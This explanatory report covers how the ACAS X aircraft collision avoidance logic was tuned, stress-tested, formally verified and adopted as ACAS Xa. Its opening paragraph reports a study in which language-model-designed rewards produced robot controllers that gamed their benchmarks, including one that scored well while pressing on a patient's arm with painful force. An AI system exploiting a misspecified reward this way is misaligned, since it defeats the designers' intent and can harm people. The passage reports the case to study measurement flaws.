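A fixed measure can also be wrong. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward function, trains a simulated robot with it and revises it according to the results. On two tasks that required a humanoid robot to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained controllers earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward. Two of the researchers watched all nine and judged them all unnatural. They also wrote a controller by hand that earned a similar reward by hopping backwards.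 In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch while pressing on their arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

The benchmarks had left out how the robot should move and how much force it could use. ACAS X's developers could also leave a requirement out of their metrics. That is a good reason for analysts to keep inspecting individual encounters and for pilots to keep trying the logic in a simulator, even when a candidate beats TCAS II on every metric.

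## Faults found by stress tests and formal proofs

Rare failures are hard to detect from average results. If a flaw in the logic causes one NMAC in ten million encounters, a test with 100,000 encounters will almost certainly miss it. Researchers at NASA, Carnegie Mellon University and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory therefore searched for failures directly, mostly working with the ACAS X team.

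### The same costs on a finer grid

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou at NASA rebuilt the 2011 logic from its published description and studied it with probabilistic model checking. This method calculates the probability of an event from every state in a model, so it accounts for rare events that might not occur in a sample of simulated encounters.

In one experiment, researchers made the logic table finer and kept the costs the same. The 2011 logic divided relative altitude into steps of 100 ft and vertical rates into steps of 250 ft/min, and they made these steps two to five times finer. The new versions had significantly more near mid-air collisions (NMACs) than the original, although the researchers had expected fewer, and they gave significantly fewer alerts.

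The finer versions were better as measured by the cost function. They used the more precise information to avoid alerts, and this lowered the expected total cost by more than the extra NMACs raised it.

The coarse grid had probably been making the logic cautious. The model treats an aircraft between two grid points as if it might be at either, so an intruder 150 ft away counts as equally likely to be 100 ft or 200 ft away. This has much the same effect as assuming larger random accelerations. When the two researchers evaluated the original logic on a much finer grid, its calculated probability of an NMAC fell from 0.00049 to 0.00029. An alert cost of 0.01 was therefore safer on the coarse grid than on a fine one, and refining the grid would have meant retuning the costs.

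They did this with a search that, unlike Smith's, can prove that no suitable costs exist. Dynamic programming finds the lowest possible total for any set of costs, so each trial rules out all results that would have a lower total at those costs. The search then tries new costs where the gap between the results found and those not yet ruled out is largest. It took little more than 100 trials to reach the target of matching the original logic on every measure.

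| Per encounter | Original, on the grid used for the search | New costs, same grid | Original, on a much finer grid | New costs, much finer grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an NMAC | 0.000485 | 0.000419 | 0.000290 | 0.000231 |
| Alerts | 0.6310 | 0.6306 | 0.6245 | 0.6308 |
| Strengthenings | 0.083 | 0.081 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Reversals | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.019 |

On the grid used for the search, the new design was at least as good on every measure. On the finer grid, it had 20% fewer NMACs but slightly more alerts, so it would have failed a rule requiring it to be at least as good on every measure.

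Von Essen and Giannakopoulou recommended refining the altitude steps before the vertical-rate steps when table space is limited. The run 13 table had 50 ft steps near the intruder's altitude, half the spacing used in 2011. But the researchers report no change in response to their work, and the developers may have refined the grid for other reasons.

The study also found split advisories, in which one alert ends and another soon begins. In one example, the logic issued a climb advisory to a descending crew, ended it after two seconds, and issued a descend advisory one second later. The 2011 costs may have encouraged this, since the reward for a second without an alert made a split advisory cost slightly less than a reversal. By the time the study appeared in 2014, the online cost for quick new alerts had already made it cost more.

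Most NMACs in the model happened because pilots responded late, with the costs playing little part. From the worst starting state, the probability of an NMAC was 0.00069, but it fell to 0.000000023 if the pilot always responded at once.

### Proving that an advisory is safe

Any mistake in the model carries over into the results of model checking. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for ACAS X* (2015), instead started from the equations of motion. For each advisory, they derived a safe region, the set of all intruder positions and speeds for which an NMAC cannot occur if the pilot follows the advisory.

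Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,500 ft/min (25 ft/s) when the system tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 ft/min. The weakest response that still counts as obeying is to pull up at a quarter of g until the aircraft climbs at that rate, and then to hold it. If $u$ is the vertical speed at the start, $v$ the advised speed and $a$ the acceleration, the change in altitude after $t$ seconds is:

$$h(t) = \begin{cases} ut + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 & \text{if } t < (v-u)/a \\[4pt] vt - \dfrac{(v-u)^2}{2a} & \text{afterwards} \end{cases}$$

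With these numbers, the aircraft first loses 39 ft. It returns to its starting altitude after about 6 seconds and is 100 ft above it after about 10. Any stronger response keeps it on or above this path. A level intruder at the same starting altitude is therefore in the safe region if it needs more than about 10 seconds to come within 500 ft horizontally. A level intruder more than 139 ft below that altitude is in the safe region at any distance.

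The team used KeYmaera, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof, to prove that no near mid-air collision can occur as long as the system issues each advisory only within that advisory's safe region. A second version of the proof allows for a delay before the pilot responds.

The proofs assume that the system knows both aircraft's positions exactly, that neither aircraft turns, and that the intruder keeps a constant vertical speed. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* later extended the approach to intruders that turn or change their vertical speed within limits. Some limit is necessary because no advice can guarantee safety from an intruder more maneuverable than the aircraft trying to avoid it.

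### Comparing the proofs with the real table

The team then looked up the advisory that ACAS X gives in each state and checked whether the state was in the safe region for that advisory. They counted a state as a counterexample if it was outside that region and a different advisory would have been safe.

The comparison began in 2015 with 4.5 million head-on states from run 12. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) extended it to every grid point of run 13. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) added a more lenient test, which accepts an advisory if a later one can still prevent a near mid-air collision.

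| Logic | Condition for passing | States examined | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 12 | Safe if the pilot follows it indefinitely | 4,461,600 | 32,782 (0.7%) |
| Run 13 | The same, with a three-second delay | 648,591,384,375 | 15.2 billion (2.3%) |
| Run 13 | A later advisory can still prevent an NMAC | 648,591,384,375 | 32 to 899 million (0.005% to 0.14%) |

The other 97.7% of states in the second row include unsafe ones in which no advisory could have passed the test, such as those where the aircraft were already too close.

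The counts also depend on how the pilot is assumed to behave. In the lenient test, with a pilot who holds a steady vertical speed until responding, a longer delay reduced the number of counterexamples from 266 million to 32 million. The number fell because fewer states have any safe advisory when the pilot responds late, and a state without one does not count as a counterexample. The drop therefore does not show that slow pilots are safer.

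### "Do not climb" on the way to a collision

One counterexample from run 13 begins with two aircraft flying head-on, 4,000 ft apart and closing at 180 ft/s. The aircraft with ACAS X is 1,200 ft below the intruder and climbing at 3,000 ft/min, while the intruder is descending at the same rate. ACAS X issues a "Do not climb" advisory, and the pilot levels off at once. The altitudes below follow from these starting values and are relative to the starting altitude of the aircraft with ACAS X.

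| Time | Horizontal distance | Intruder | Own aircraft, if it keeps climbing | Own aircraft, if it follows the advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4,000 ft | 1,200 ft | 0 ft | 0 ft |
| 6 s | 2,920 ft | 900 ft | 300 ft | 155 ft |
| 12 s | 1,840 ft | 600 ft | 600 ft | 155 ft |
| 22.2 s | 0 ft | 89 ft | 1,111 ft | 155 ft |

The advisory reduces the vertical separation to 66 ft, which is an NMAC. Without it, the aircraft would have passed through the intruder's altitude while the two were still 1,840 ft apart, and would have been about 1,000 ft above the intruder when they met.

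Inspection of the table showed that this advice came mainly from an inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing. The numbers are consistent with this, because if the aircraft had been going to meet after 12 seconds, climbing would have led to a collision, while leveling off would have left 445 ft between them. The advice was reasonable for an encounter with different timing, so changing the cost of an alert would have been the wrong remedy. Jeannin and colleagues report that work to improve the timing estimate was under way because of this counterexample.

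The papers on run 12 and run 13 both describe a similar encounter, with lower vertical speeds and the same mistaken advice. Jeannin and colleagues report that the ACAS X team had found it independently in simulations and was addressing it in a later revision.

### Faults and deliberate risks

Most of the 15 billion counterexamples were probably not faults. The strict test rejects any first advisory that is too mild to be enough on its own, but the tuned logic often starts with mild advice and strengthens it if the danger grows. When the researchers ran many of these cases through the full system, later advisories resolved many of them. The test also assumes that a climbing intruder will keep climbing, although real aircraft often level off.

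The 2016 paper supports this reading. Its strict test covered only the 196 billion states in which no advisory was yet active, but still found about 15 billion counterexamples. Nearly all the disagreements therefore seem to concern the first advisory of an encounter, where the developers had deliberately accepted some risk to avoid disruptive alerts.

The counterexamples that also fail the lenient test are more worrying, because no later advisory is guaranteed to correct them. In one, the aircraft is descending at 2,000 ft/min, and the intruder, 300 ft above and 1,500 ft away, is descending at 3,000 ft/min. ACAS X issues an advisory to maintain the descent. The strongest descent it can order is 2,500 ft/min, which is too slow to keep the aircraft below the intruder. The pilot could not respond to a new advisory until seven seconds after the first, when climbing would no longer prevent an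 NMAC either. An initial advisory to climb, or just not to descend, would have let the intruder pass safely below.

Even the lenient test gives false alarms, because it requires a single later advisory, fixed in advance, to work however the pilot flies in the meantime. ACAS X can instead choose the later advisory after seeing what the pilot does. Jeannin and colleagues turned their results into test encounters for the developers but did not publish how many were real faults.

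They also discussed three ways for the developers to use the safe regions:

- add a prohibitive cost to the optimization for any advisory outside its safe region;
- check each advisory in flight and replace it if it is not provably safe;
- add an online cost that discourages such advisories.

The first option resembles the tuning team's infinite cost on second reversals. But with the strict safe regions, it would also prohibit much of the mild initial advice that the team had spent several runs trying to achieve. The lenient regions would be a better basis for a ban. Jeannin and colleagues say these options are under discussion and do not report a decision.

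### Searching for a likely accident

The proofs cover the grid points of the table, but in flight the system interpolates between them and can issue an advisory that is not the best choice at any of the surrounding points. The comparison also left out the online costs. *Adaptive Stress Testing* describes a method that avoids both limitations by running prototype ACAS X software from the FAA in a simulator.

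In this method, a search program controls the random events in an encounter, mainly how each pilot flies when no advisory is active. It looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in an NMAC, and gives each simulated encounter a score:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t \log p_t + \begin{cases} R & \text{if there is an NMAC} \\ -d & \text{if there is not} \end{cases}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of the random events in second $t$, $R$ is a bonus for finding an NMAC, and $d$ is the smallest distance between the aircraft. The distance penalty steers the search toward accidents before it has found one. The sum of logarithms favors likely sequences. For example, three maneuvers that each have a probability of 1 in 50 have a combined probability of 1 in 125,000, so an accident that needs all three would score lower than one that needs a single maneuver with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

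The search builds a tree of possible continuations and spends most of its time on the promising branches, but still tries some of the others. With the same computing time, ordinary random simulation found no NMACs. *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system* (2016) had also calculated the most likely sequences leading to chosen events, but it used a simplified mathematical model of flight and of ACAS X.

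The researchers searched 100 encounters between two aircraft that both carried run 13 and found an NMAC in 18 of them. Because the search was designed to produce NMACs, 18% is not an accident rate. The simulated sensors were perfect, so sensor errors caused none of the failures, and the test could not find failures that depend on such errors.

Several of these NMACs happened because the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting. In one case, the system told the crew of the higher aircraft to climb. That aircraft descended past the other one during the pilot's five-second delay, so its climb took it back toward the other aircraft. The system then reversed its advice, but too late.

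In other cases, two level aircraft were about to pass at different altitudes when one suddenly climbed or descended toward the other, too late for any advisory to take effect. The tuning of ACAS X had removed many of the preventive advisories that TCAS II issued at 500 ft of separation, which were meant to guard against this danger. The researchers note that the designers could make the system intervene earlier, but with more alerts. They considered such maneuvers too rare to justify the extra alerts.

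The clearest fault appeared in encounters between three aircraft. Each pair of aircraft exchanges messages to agree on which will climb and which will descend, so an aircraft can receive contradictory messages from the other two. Normally it stays level while the others climb and descend around it. But in some encounters, all three received contradictory messages and were told to fly at the same vertical rate, so they gained no vertical separation. The fault came from the coordination rules, which the offline costs do not control. The developers already knew of the problem, and the TCAS and ACAS X teams were working on it.

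### Where TCAS II succeeds and ACAS X fails

ACAS X could be safer than TCAS II on average and still fail in encounters that the older system handles well. To find such encounters, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, ran two simulators side by side, one with run 15 of ACAS X and one with TCAS II. They gave the search a bonus for an NMAC with ACAS X and an equal penalty for one with TCAS II. They also rewarded it for bringing the aircraft close together in the ACAS X simulator and keeping them apart in the TCAS II simulator.

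Lee and colleagues added a large penalty to the score for cases where a pilot accelerated hard against an advisory. The ACAS X team already knew that an NMAC could occur in such cases and wanted to see other failures.

The search started from 2,700 situations and kept the ten highest-scoring sequences from each. Of these 27,000 sequences, 28 ended in a near mid-air collision (NMAC) while ACAS X was in use, and those 28 came from only 10 of the starting situations.

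In one encounter, two aircraft approached each other vertically, each climbing or descending at more than 4,200 ft/min. ACAS X advised both crews to level off, but they could not do so before the aircraft crossed in altitude. It then strengthened the advisories without reversing their directions, which brought the aircraft back together. With TCAS II in the same encounter, the crews received no advisory and the aircraft passed without an NMAC.

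In another encounter, one aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 4,800 ft/min. TCAS II alerted both crews earlier than ACAS X did and prevented the NMAC. This sequence was far more likely under the encounter model than the previous one, although Lee and colleagues still considered it very rare in practice. In a third, two aircraft turned toward each other, and ACAS X issued its first advisories nine seconds before the NMAC. The pilots needed five of those seconds to respond. TCAS II again alerted earlier and kept the aircraft apart.

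Lee and colleagues attribute some of these failures to ACAS X alerting later, which also reduces unnecessary alerts. Designers have to weigh the rare encounters where an earlier alert would help against the much more common ones where it would only be a nuisance.

The same search with the two systems swapped found 39 sequences, from 22 starting situations, in which TCAS II had an NMAC and ACAS X did not. The number of starting situations is the fairer comparison, since sequences from the same start may be nearly identical. In several of the failures, TCAS II first advised the crews to cross in altitude and then reversed its advice.

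The researchers reported their results to the ACAS X team, and these became part of the safety case for certification. The researchers do not describe any resulting change to the costs.

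## The version adopted in 2018 and its record since

In 2018, the FAA presented RTCA with test results for version 0.10.3 of ACAS Xa, and RTCA accepted the system on 20 September. *Adaptive Stress Testing* gives some of these results.

| Measure | Encounters | TCAS II | ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an NMAC, US encounter model | 5,956,128 | 0.000218 | 0.000174 | 20% |
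| Probability of an NMAC, SAVAL encounters | 75,173,906 | 0.000436 | 0.000363 | 17% |
| Probability of an NMAC, SA01 encounters | 100,000 | 0.0411 | 0.0187 | 54% |
| Alerts, counted per aircraft | 293,101 | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
| Corrective alerts at 500 ft of separation | 175,184 | 14,912 | 9,919 | 33% |
| Altitude crossings | 293,101 | 3,196 | 1,582 | 51% |
| Reversals | 293,101 | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

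The last four rows come from replayed TRAMS encounters. SAVAL is probably a version of AVAL, an older European encounter model. SA01 contains only vertical chases, in which versions of TCAS II before 7.1 often failed to reverse their advice. A corrective alert requires a change in vertical rate, which for a level aircraft means a climb or descent.

ACAS Xa did better than TCAS II on all seven measures. Those measures do not include strengthenings, on which run 9 had done slightly worse than TCAS II in 2013.

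### Smaller gains than in 2013

| Reduction compared with TCAS II | Run 9 (2013) | Version 0.10.3 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| NMACs, US encounter model | 59% | 20% |
| Alerts | 50% or 59% | 52% |
| Climbs and descents at 500 ft of separation | 58% | 33% |
| Altitude crossings | 53% | 51% |
| Reversals | 65% or 68% | 46% |

Alerts and crossings fell by about as much as in 2013, but the other three gains shrank. The 2018 replay used nearly three times as many encounters, which makes its percentages more precise but does not push them up or down. With this many reversals, chance would rarely move the 46% figure by more than about six points. The smaller gains must therefore be due to differences in the kind of traffic, the logic, or both.

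The mix of traffic can greatly affect the reduction in alerts. Run 9 reduced alerts by only 30% in Castle's broader set of traffic. If the larger set of 2018 included more parallel approaches or formation flights, the gains could have shrunk even with identical logic. There is no public breakdown of the 2018 results by airport or type of flight.

Later tuning goals could also account for the extra reversals. EUROCONTROL notes that international standards and European law require a collision avoidance system to deal with vertical chases in which one aircraft ignores its advice. ACAS Xa more than halved the NMACs in the SA01 set. Logic that reverses readily in a chase will probably also reverse more often in ordinary traffic. In the 2018 replay, about 0.46% of ACAS Xa's alerts involved a reversal, compared with 0.41% for TCAS II. In 2013, reversals had fallen by more than alerts.

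The drop in the safety gain from 59% to 20% is harder to interpret. One possible cause is a change in what the tests counted. In an invented example, TCAS II leaves 36 NMACs and ACAS Xa leaves 15, a reduction of 58%. Adding 70 NMACs that neither system can prevent, for example because an altimeter is wrong, raises the totals to 106 and 85, a reduction of only 20%. The developers did start to tune for altimeter errors after run 9.

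The developers may also have traded some safety for other improvements, as the experts whom Lepird's team consulted were willing to do in 2015. Testing run 9 on the 2018 encounters would show how much of the change came from the logic, but nobody has published such a test.

### European requests

RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published the standard together in the autumn of 2018, before Europe had finished its own evaluation. Bill Booth, who chaired EUROCAE's working group, told the EUROCONTROL newsletter NETALERT (2018) that a study of European airspace would follow in early 2019.

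In November 2015, Europe's SESAR programme published criteria to guide the development of ACAS Xa. SESAR wanted fewer alerts when an aircraft levels off 1,000 ft above or below another, since these are the main nuisance alerts in Europe, where 500 ft encounters are rare. If an alert was necessary, SESAR preferred to have the climbing or descending aircraft level off early and leave the level aircraft alone.

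EUROCONTROL later compared ACAS Xa with TCAS II on these criteria. It assessed safety using simulated encounters, and alerts using mostly radar recordings from 12 million flight hours. The version it tested included a change made to the logic after adoption.

| SESAR's criterion | Result with ACAS Xa |
|---|---|
| Risk ratio at least 5% lower, ideally 25% | 16% to 24% lower |
| At least 5% fewer alerts, ideally 25% | About 60% fewer (638 instead of 1,624) |
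| At least 5% fewer alerts when one aircraft levels off 1,000 ft from a level one | 86% fewer |
| No increase in alerts for aircraft that level off from a climb or descent slower than 1,500 ft/min | 6 instead of 1 |
| Corrective alerts in at least 95% of very close encounters | 85%, compared with 97% for TCAS II |
| No increase in strengthenings | 66% fewer against unequipped aircraft, 84% fewer when both aircraft had a system |
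| No increase in reversals | More than twice as many against unequipped aircraft |

The safety gain is close to the 17% and 20% measured in 2018, although EUROCONTROL used a new model of European traffic. The 59% from 2013 therefore seems to be a poor estimate of the adopted version's gain.

Strengthenings fell in Europe by more than alerts did, possibly because of later tuning or the different traffic. Reversals against unequipped aircraft rose, which is consistent with the later logic reversing more readily when it cannot coordinate with the intruder. In simulated encounters where both aircraft had a collision avoidance system, there were 82% fewer reversals.

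### One table for two kinds of traffic

The table has no variable for the region, so the developers needed one set of costs that worked on both continents. This is easier because the two main kinds of nuisance encounter occupy different parts of the table. In the American kind, both aircraft are level and 500 ft apart. In the European kind, at least one aircraft is climbing or descending toward its assigned altitude.

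The cost on changes in vertical rate discourages needless climbs and descents in both the American and European cases. The developers could then check each case on a separate set of encounters.

There is no public record of which costs the developers changed for Europe. It is unknown whether any such changes contributed to the smaller American gain at 500 ft.

### Two results that Europe accepted

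EUROCONTROL found one altitude band, between 5,000 and 13,500 ft, in which ACAS Xa was less safe than TCAS II when both aircraft had a system. The risk ratio rose from 0.36% with TCAS II to 0.46% with ACAS Xa, or to 0.40% if the intruder broadcast its position by ADS-B. The extra NMACs came from vertical chases in which ACAS Xa issued a level-off advisory that took one aircraft through the other's altitude.

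EUROCONTROL weighed this loss against a larger gain in encounters where one of the two pilots ignores the advice. In those encounters, ACAS Xa lowers the risk ratio from 3.9% to 2.1%. This gain of 1.8 percentage points is 18 times the loss of 0.1 points, so ACAS Xa is safer overall in this band if more than one pilot in 18 fails to follow an advisory. EUROCONTROL writes that operational studies suggest the real share is higher. It still asked for an assessment of whether the developers could reduce the added risk without making something else worse.

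The other result concerned very close encounters, which EUROCONTROL defines as those in which aircraft pass within half a nautical mile and 400 ft of each other near airports, or one nautical mile and 600 ft en route. Of 86 such encounters in the radar recordings, 13 produced no corrective alert from ACAS Xa, compared with 2 for TCAS II. All 13 involved aircraft that were converging very slowly. SESAR had classed this criterion as mandatory for ACAS Xa. The RTCA and EUROCAE working groups still accepted the result as part of the trade for fewer alerts, and EUROCONTROL recommended telling pilots about it in training.

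### Revisions since adoption

The standard has changed several times since 2018. RTCA (2020) reports that its committee approved a first set of changes in August 2019. According to EUROCAE's *ED-256 Ch. 1*, these corrected problems from the first implementations and added proposals that the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wanted included.

A further change proposal, CP1, altered the threat resolution module, the part of ACAS Xa that chooses advisories. The FAA included CP1 in its equipment standard in February 2020, and EUROCONTROL tested the version with this change. The module contains the cost table, the online costs and the rules for traffic advisories. There is no public information on which of these CP1 changed, so it is unclear whether anyone has retuned the cost function since adoption.

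Some other changes clearly did not involve the costs. Developers used European data to improve the software that tracks other aircraft. Katz and colleagues also describe a nine-month evaluation in which airline pilots flew with ACAS Xa across the United States. The evaluation showed that the traffic advisory logic needed updates and the tracker needed further adjustment.

In September 2022, EASA asked for a single document containing all the corrections, so that European rules could refer to a "clean" standard, according to RTCA minutes (2023). EUROCAE (2023) announced the revised standard in June 2023. Katz and colleagues list the American edition, DO-385A, as the current standard for ACAS Xa.

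### The cost of another round of tuning

Before ACAS X was adopted, Suchy told Aerospace America that it would be far easier to change than TCAS II. A new table is quick to compute, but the 2025 survey by Katz and colleagues still lists the expense of repeating the simulations as a challenge, without giving a figure.

The safety tests in EUROCONTROL's evaluation covered about 140 million combinations of encounters and system behavior and took about three months on cloud computers. The tests of alerts took about another week.

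Most of this work is needed because NMACs are rare. When both aircraft have a collision avoidance system, so few NMACs remain at high altitude that EUROCONTROL estimated it would need about 420 million encounters to tell ACAS Xa and TCAS II apart. Better logic leaves even fewer NMACs to count, so comparing systems takes even more encounters.

Even if developers use surrogate models during tuning, the candidate they choose still needs a full evaluation, followed by approval from standards bodies and regulators. The European rule that allowed ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS II came five years after the FAA's equipment standard of February 2020. It is unclear how much of that delay came from testing.

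### Use in service

In 2015, MIT Lincoln Laboratory expected more than 30,000 aircraft to eventually carry ACAS Xa. The SESAR Joint Undertaking expected airlines to begin adopting it voluntarily between 2020 and 2023, but nobody had applied for certification in the United States by September 2023. The European ATM Master Plan gives the end of 2025 as the target for first operation and the end of 2035 for full operation.

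Regulators now allow ACAS Xa but do not require it. A February 2025 regulation (European Union, 2025) requires turbine-powered aeroplanes above 5,700 kg, or with more than 19 passenger seats, to carry either TCAS II version 7.1 or ACAS Xa. The FAA permits ACAS Xa or any of three versions of TCAS II. It stopped accepting applications for new TCAS II equipment in March 2022, which should gradually move manufacturers toward ACAS Xa, but airlines can keep the systems they have.

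As of December 2026, there appears to be no public count of aircraft that carry ACAS Xa and no published analysis of its alerts in regular airline service. The reductions in alerts, reversals and NMACs therefore all come from simulations, some of which replay real traffic. The nine-month evaluation came closest to regular service, but Katz and colleagues give no alert counts from it.

This evidence can already be collected, because ACAS Xa broadcasts its advisories just as TCAS II does. EUROCONTROL recommended monitoring ACAS Xa closely from its first day in European service, citing two recent faults in TCAS II equipment that had escaped careful testing and taken more than a year to detect and correct.

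Monitoring will also have to cover a long period in which both systems share the airspace. EUROCONTROL's simulations suggest that pilots will receive more altitude-crossing advisories during this transition than they do today, even though a fleet equipped entirely with ACAS Xa would produce about 40% fewer. The simulated pilots always followed these advisories, but real pilots are already reluctant to do so.
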